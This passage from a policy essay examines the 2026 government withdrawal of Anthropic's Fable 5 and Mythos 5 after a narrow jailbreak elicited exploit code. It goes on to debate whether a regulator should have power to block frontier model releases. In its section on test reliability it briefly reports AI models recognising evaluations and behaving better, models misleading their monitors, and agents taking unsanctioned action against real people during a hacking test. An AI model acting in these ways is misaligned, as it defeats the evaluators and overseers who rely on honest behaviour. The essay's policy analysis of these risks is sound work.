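Drug testing was also immature when Congress gave the FDA its veto. WETA cites historians who describe many of the laboratory and animal tests of the time as "poorly conceived and carelessly executed". The 1962 law required companies to prove effectiveness with adequate and well-controlled studies, but the FDA did not specify in detail what qualified until 1970. Companies had a strong reason to improve their trials because they could not sell a drug without these studies. A similar requirement might improve AI evaluations, though eight years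 of argument over what counts as a good test would span several generations of models.

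## The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market using export controls, which normally restrict what American companies may sell or send abroad. Congress had written laws specifically for drugs, chemicals and mergers, but none for frontier models.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

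Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one, which led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday 11 June, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

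For about 24 hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes and mentioned a "national security threat" without describing it. Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

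Until that letter arrived, the government was like an agency with information but no veto. It knew of a weakness and raised it at the highest level, but the developer kept selling the model. The developer stopped less than five hours after the letter arrived.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The restrictions applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models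 off for everyone.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Since the letter gave no reason, the government's case comes mostly from what officials told reporters and from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In Sacks's account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused the company of putting its product ahead of safety.

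Officials had other worries too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, suggests that Washington also feared an adversary might steal the model's weights.

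These concerns call for different remedies. A better filter would deal with the jailbreak, but the government needed time to repair its own systems, and only tighter security at Anthropic would protect the weights. With a written finding, the company would have known which of these concerns it had to address.

Anthropic replied on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

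If Anthropic's finding is correct, attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from that finding, and one weak demonstration doesn't show how far a skilled attacker could have taken the method. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass opened up dangerous abilities. The officials never published a technical finding that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

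Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. In June, Transformer had called the decision arbitrary and said it was not based on any formal testing process, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Either CAISI's opinion did not decide the outcome, or officials were worried about something other than the safeguards.

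Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would "essentially halt" all new frontier launches, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. But the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its complaint was about the evidence and procedure used in this case.

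### A rule about foreigners

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's office, privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau does not have to publish a rule or consult anyone first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to particular buyers in China, but one that applied to every foreign national was unprecedented. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not needed sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

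Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, which makes the regulation an odd basis for cutting off Canadians.

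More basically, using a hosted model may not be an export at all. When somebody in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, a server runs the model and sends back text, but the weights stay where they are. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said remote use of software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

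Rozenshtein suggests one argument for the government, that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another, that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay questions this argument because the rules don't treat showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. It calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein considered it at least plausible.

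Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to set the directive aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little reason to decide what counts as an export.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order named foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Transformer goes further, arguing that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew the order would have that effect. Officials had spent the previous day asking Anthropic to pull the model altogether, which supports this view.

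The letter was much stronger than the statutory vetoes in the bills before Congress. Lutnick did not state any test that the models had failed, and he did not need any other department to agree. Anthropic had to apply for permission, so if officials had never replied, the models would have stayed off the market. The restrictions had no end date. They also covered some internal use, because Anthropic's foreign employees could not work with the models. A restriction under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would instead require written grounds, an opportunity for a hearing and an expiry date, although the whole shutdown would have fitted within the first 45 days of such a restriction.

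### The return of the models

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the negotiations. Fortune (2026) reported that the officials told the company the restrictions would end once it addressed the government's security concerns.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that the talks had "yielded significant progress". This sequence makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

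For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick announced on 30 June that the controls were "withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. They had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

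Lutnick attached conditions. In a letter that DW describes, citing Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly committed to giving officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to providing staff and computing power to help test them.

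The government had therefore obtained better information by using a power to act. No federal statute entitled it to early access or to reports of misuse, and until June it had relied on goodwill for both. But these terms apply to one company and depend on a threat whose legality no court has confirmed.

The shutdown harmed security as well as Anthropic's sales. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and saw only questions that "normal defenders would ask". She thought the government had damaged its own interests. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments also lost a tool that many were using to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had called for measures to prevent suppliers from disabling AI systems that American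 forces depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight".

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead. The public launch followed the next day, 13 days later than it would have been without the request. Later that month, Google said that it had also given the government a model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

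Officials were open about the pressure. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" that it could use if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. An official cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

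The White House met the deadline at the start of August for finishing the voluntary review framework that the executive order required. On 4 August it went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Axios reported that the framework would probably cover confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders.

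The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. That would spare small developers some paperwork, but a model's cost is an unreliable guide to its danger. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, so the biggest companies knew rules that many of their smaller competitors didn't.

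The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped a developer from sharing a model with other governments. The last question particularly matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

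### Has voluntary review become licensing?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both think so, and Cato calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". They want different things from Congress. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June order may have been legitimate. It proposes a temporary statutory power with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It mainly fears favouritism, because officials acting under secret rules could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

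Cato generally opposes requiring approval for AI models and prefers other ways of handling risk, but it considers the current system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A drug company at least gets published reasons and a chance to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence it had mostly heard by word of mouth.

The term "licensing" is only partly accurate, because a licensing law would require approval for every covered model. In the summer of 2026 the government stopped one company's two models and asked another company to delay a launch, while officials said that other models on the market did not pose the same risk. This looks more like a stop order that every developer knows about. Still, the distinction may make little difference to the few companies at the frontier, since a developer that has seen a rival lose its best model three days after launch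 has a strong reason to seek approval before releasing its own.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already fighting the government over its use of another power designed for a different purpose. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from suppliers that might compromise them. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any such restrictions. The law firm HSF Kramer treats the designation and the export order as parts of one shift, in which the government wants unrestricted use of AI models for itself and tighter limits on who else can have them.

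The courts have reached different results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the same law firm's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

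Both decisions can stand because the cases concern different statutes. A developer that defeats one old power in court may therefore still face another. The results were also hard to predict. In June Rozenshtein thought the designation legally dubious and the export order more defensible, but the appeals court later upheld the designation.

A supply-chain designation limits who will buy from a company but does not block a release. It matters to the Fable episode mainly because it made the government's motives harder to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, though officials denied that any such models existed. The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's limits on Claude, and the Commerce Department then objected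 that the company's limits on Fable 5 were too weak. Both complaints may have been sincere. A published test would have let outsiders check whether another company's model would have received the same treatment.

Anthropic has since begun developing a possible test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The test would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A company should not set the standard for its own recall, but CAISI could adopt a similar test and publish the score at which the government would act.

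### The case that existing powers were enough

Kessler does not think that more regulation means more national security, and the events of June give him a reasonable argument. The White House heard about the jailbreak on a Thursday, and the model was offline by Friday night. Anthropic improved its safeguards, promised closer cooperation and had the model available again within three weeks. Other developers took notice without receiving an order. Congress has yet to pass any of the bills that would create a dedicated power. A new agency would cost money, might be slower and could require approval for models that nobody is worried about. HSF Kramer also suggests that negotiation may serve a company better than litigation, which counts in favour of an informal system.

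On this view, the lack of a set test is an advantage because officials can respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee, and developers can't design their models to fall just below a published threshold.

The speed of the withdrawal shows only that the government could remove a model, and it is far from clear that this one needed removing. The informality of the process may also discourage people from reporting problems. A developer that saw a private report lead to a worldwide shutdown in two days may share less with officials next time, and a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to mention it.

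The order also worked partly because of circumstances that may not recur. Anthropic is an American company that could switch off its own servers, and it decided not to go to court. It also couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship. If it can identify its customers' nationality next time, it could obey an identical order and keep selling the model to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it.

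Export control is weakest against open-weight models. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Anthropic's letter arrived three days after launch, which would have been too late to contain an open-weight model.

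## Objections to a power to block, and the replies

Anthropic still wanted Congress to give officials a veto after it was forced to withdraw its models, but the same events persuaded others that officials should not have one. Critics doubt that an agency could tell dangerous models from safe ones, that it would have the staff to try, or that it would treat companies fairly. They also point out that an American order cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model. The bills and proposals contain four main protections, which answer some of these objections much better than others: a narrow trigger, approval by a court, a time limit on each order, and a duty to treat equally capable models alike.

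### False alarms

If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. So only 16 of the 114 flagged models, about 14%, are dangerous.

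An agency that blocked every flagged model would make about six mistaken blocks for each correct one. Blocking would do more good than harm, on average, only if a correct block prevented more than about six times the harm a mistaken one caused. With 20 releases a year, the agency would block about two safe models every year and a dangerous one about every three years. It would miss a dangerous model about once in 12 years.

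Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how long a block lasts. In the earlier example of a $2 billion launch, the model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, or an average harm of $10 billion. If a mistaken block lasts a few weeks and costs $500 million, the agency should block the model, because the harm avoided only has to exceed about $3 billion. If the block is permanent and a mistake costs $2 billion, the harm avoided has to exceed about $12 billion, so the agency should allow the release. But a short block only postpones the harm if it doesn't give the developer enough time to fix the problem.

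The agency can also test a flagged model again before acting, or set a stricter standard:

| Method | Dangerous models flagged, out of 20 | Safe models flagged, out of 980 | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Mistaken blocks per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 16 | 98 | 14% | 6.1 |
| One stricter test, which catches 50% of dangerous models and flags 1% of safe ones | 10 | About 10 | 51% | 1.0 |
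| Two tests with unrelated errors, both of which must flag the model | About 13 | About 10 | 57% | 0.8 |
| One test that half of the 16 models it would have caught recognise and pass | 8 | 98 | 8% | 12.3 |

A second test makes a correct result much more likely, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two teams that gave volunteers the same stand-in tasks would probably make the same mistakes.

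### How good are the tests?

Nobody knows the real error rates. Critics of a veto can find some of their best evidence in Khan's annotations to OpenAI's blueprint, although Khan does not argue against a veto there. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is improving itself, and no agreed method even for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons.

Test results also depend on the tester's skill. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Testers have to experiment to find the setup that shows everything the model can do. They may then need to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it failed a question only because the question was flawed.

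Different testers find different vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A success like that proves that the safeguards can fail, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they work, because the next team may be better or luckier, as Amazon's researchers were with Fable 5.

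A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Mills's sources already describe some models that mislead the people who monitor them. But models can also misbehave in tests, as when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test at UK AISI. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore a useful warning, and stronger evidence than good behaviour, which may only mean that the model recognised the test.

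This is a serious problem for tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of ability are harder to fool, because a model would have to do badly on purpose, and a working exploit written in a test proves that the model can write one. A veto is therefore easier to justify if it is triggered by something a model has done in a test. Prior approval is harder to justify, because the agency has to rely on a model's reassuring results to declare it safe.

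Unreliable tests don't justify leaving the decision with the developer, who relies on much the same tests and has more to gain from reading them optimistically. Of the four protections, a time limit helps most with false alarms because it limits the harm each one does. A narrow trigger makes them rarer but lets a larger number of dangerous models through, as the stricter test in the table does. A judge can check whether officials followed their own method but can't make it more accurate. Equal treatment helps indirectly, since an agency that has to run the same test on every comparable model will notice if nearly all of them fail. The agency will still have very few disasters to check its predictions against, so its error rates may remain guesswork for years.

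### Twenty or thirty people

CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute (Mahmood, 2026). The UK institute had roughly 100 in May. ABC News reports that people have since left CAISI, including a director who resigned after a few months.

Its basic budget has been $10 million a year for three years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for about 28 of them, with nothing left for computing power. Several people have proposed larger budgets:

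| Annual budget | Basis |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress for 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | The House bill to establish CAISI in law |
| $26 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate for a minimal agency |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate for all of CAISI's current tasks |
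| Close to $100 million | Representative Obernolte's estimate |

Almost nobody defends the present budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer also cites a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million.

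These estimates do not include the cost of a veto, which would also require lawyers and people to run hearings, so $84 million is probably too low. Even so, the sum is small for this industry. If five developers split the $84 million, each would pay about $17 million a year.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. Mahmood writes that most federal employees cannot earn more than $195,200, whereas the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Recruits from the industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Kratsios suggests recruiting experts for short "tours of duty". This would make them easier to attract, but many would soon return to the companies they had been testing.

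None of the four protections solves the shortage, and some make it worse. Officials have to justify a 90-day order again each time it runs out, and a court case takes testers away from testing. Even with a narrow trigger, the agency still has to test every model to find the few that meet it. Congress would have to fund the agency before giving it a veto, or at the same time.

### Capture by the largest developers

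An agency is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. CAISI would start with a conflict of interest, because part of its job is to help AI companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Mahmood wants it to be a "front door" where companies can also ask for help with deregulation. It would be awkward for one office to take up a developer's complaints with other agencies and then block that developer's model. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving CAISI to the energy, war or state department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth.

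Relying on companies' expertise can also lead to capture. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it". Khan proposes the ordinary American rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anybody and gives reasons for its choice. That process gives small companies and critics a hearing, but it's slow.

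Large developers might also benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to enter the frontier tier. If they cost $5 million, they would take up 0.05% of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion on AI, but 5% for a start-up that spends $100 million.

The government could spare developers the expense of testing by running and funding the tests itself. Khan points out that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new market of private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists would keep private evaluators but create an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund them. Either plan would be better than letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators, who Sexton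 expects would approve models without real scrutiny if the system is badly designed.

A duty to treat equally capable models alike stops an agency from holding a newcomer to a stricter standard, but not from setting one standard that only rich companies can meet. Court approval may even encourage leniency. A company can challenge an order that blocks its model. But American courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so nobody could easily challenge a failure to block a model, which is how a captured agency does most of its harm. Publishing the test results, as CAISI used to do, would at least let outsiders see which warnings the agency had ignored.

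### Political misuse

The Cato Institute expects an AI regulator to punish companies that the government dislikes. It compares the regulator to the FDA, which could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and considers the risk of retaliation particularly high for AI because models can produce expressive content.

Some of what has happened at CAISI supports this fear. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer writes that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official explained the move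 by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the center's findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

People on the right worry about future governments too. Mahmood wants Congress to bar CAISI from working on diversity, equity and inclusion, in case a later administration tries to make it do so. Sexton, on the center-left, accepts that this administration or a later one could use a power over releases for purposes other than safety.

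The Cato Institute itself has offered a good reply, which is that formal licensing would be better than the informal system. Officials can already hurt a developer with export controls or a supply-chain designation, so the choice is between a power with rules and one with very few. A statute helps only if officials can't keep using the older powers instead, but the FRONTIER Act would restrict those powers only where the stated reason was imminent catastrophic risk.

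The four protections answer this objection better than they answer any other. A president who wanted to punish a company would need a finding that met the trigger and, under some proposals, a judge's approval. The order would expire, and the company could point to a rival's model that had done equally badly in the same tests. But these protections depend on honest tests. If the testers answer to the White House, officials can influence the evidence the judge sees, so a judge might want a second opinion from an evaluator outside the executive branch. Favouritism towards a friendly company is harder to prevent, because officials need only leave a dangerous model alone.

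### The First Amendment

Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that constitutionally protected expression is at risk if the government can sanction AI companies without clear rules. Under the First Amendment, American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published.

It is unclear how far this applies to a frontier model. A model's weights are numbers that a computer uses to perform tasks, which makes them seem more like a machine than an essay. But people also use models to write essays, and computer code can be speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.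 The ruling is therefore not binding precedent, but it concerned the same kind of law that Lutnick used against Anthropic. Source code is also easier for people to read than weights, which is one reason Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected.

If a court treated a release as speech, the procedure for blocking it would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law under which cinemas needed a censor's permission to show a film. It held that a censor who wants to stop a film must promptly go to court and prove the case, and that any restraint before the judge decides must be brief. Americans for Responsible Innovation's emergency order comes close to meeting these requirements, because it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not come close, because an order could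 stand for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, and the company would have to bring the case.

The government could answer that it wants to block a dangerous ability, not an opinion. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedure for a permit system that did not depend on what people wanted to say. But some of a model's dangerous abilities consist of what it tells people, so the distinction may not always hold.

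A narrow trigger is especially valuable here. The government has an overwhelming interest in stopping a model that helps people make nerve agents, and a judge could examine the evidence of that danger without considering anyone's politics. If the law also covered misinformation or political manipulation, officials would have to decide which opinions were harmful, and a court would be much more likely to strike the law down.

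### Developers in other countries

David Sacks feared that a licensing regime would slow American companies down. A related objection is that licensing would achieve little, because foreign developers would release equally dangerous models anyway.

The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the strongest American ones. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can download it.

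An American block can therefore delay the spread of an ability but can't prevent it permanently. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones. If the government permanently blocks an American model in January, the public can download a Chinese one with the same ability in July. The delay is useful if software companies spend it repairing the flaws that the model can find, but it is less useful against a biological threat, since developing and distributing a vaccine may take longer.

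Delaying releases would also do limited harm to American companies. If every American release has to wait six weeks, the lead over Chinese models falls from about 26 weeks to 20 and stays there, because the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. A rule on releases would also let developers keep using their models for research during the wait. The delay would do lasting damage to American companies only if they lost enough customers to slow their later work.

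Time limits suit this situation because officials would have to check what has become available elsewhere before renewing an order. The law should also apply equally to foreign companies that offer their models to Americans, or it would put domestic developers at a disadvantage. Neither protection helps once a foreign developer has published the weights.

Officials also have to decide whether to compare a new model with what is already available. If attackers can do the same damage with Kimi, a Chinese model, blocking an American model mostly hurts its developer. But if officials always reason this way, each dangerous release becomes an excuse for the next. A sensible rule would count a rival model only if attackers could use it for the same purpose as easily and as cheaply. To apply that rule, the agency would need to keep testing foreign models. The Institute for Progress says government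 needs a better-resourced team to answer questions such as how far America is ahead of China and at what level open-weight models become an unacceptable biological risk.

Only an agreement with other governments could close this gap completely. The 1,200 AI company employees who signed the July statement wanted American support for an international effort, partly because one country can't slow the race alone.

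### A power that comes too late

Some critics think the proposed vetoes are too weak, especially those limited to imminent catastrophe. Under that limit, officials would have to wait until the danger was close and provable, which may be after the best moment to act. Most of the proposals are also open to Sexton's complaint that nobody has to decide before a launch whether to block a model.

The government has been slow to get even basic information. The Institute for Progress points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, despite more than a year of warnings that models were approaching Mythos's abilities. The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. If a verifier discovered such a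 risk on the day a developer published open weights and took the full 72 hours, people would have been copying the model for three days before the Secretary heard from the verifier.

Legislators may also act only after a shock. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might surge after "some scary thing happens" or people get hurt. A law written then could help with the next danger but not the one that prompted it.

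Defenders of a narrow trigger can fairly reply that a broader power would strengthen the other objections. It would produce more false alarms, more work for a small staff and more opportunities for officials to favour their friends, so protections that reassure one group of critics tend to alarm the other.

Legislators could avoid part of this conflict by requiring more evidence for longer orders. One failed test could justify a two-week hold, even though, with the error rates in the example, only 14% of models that fail would be dangerous. During the hold, a different team could test the model again. If it failed again, the chance that it was dangerous would be about 57%, and the agency could ask a judge for a longer order. The short hold would be a small enough burden that the agency could use it before anyone could prove an imminent catastrophe. Developers of open-weight models would have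 to submit them early enough for the first test and any hold to come before publication.
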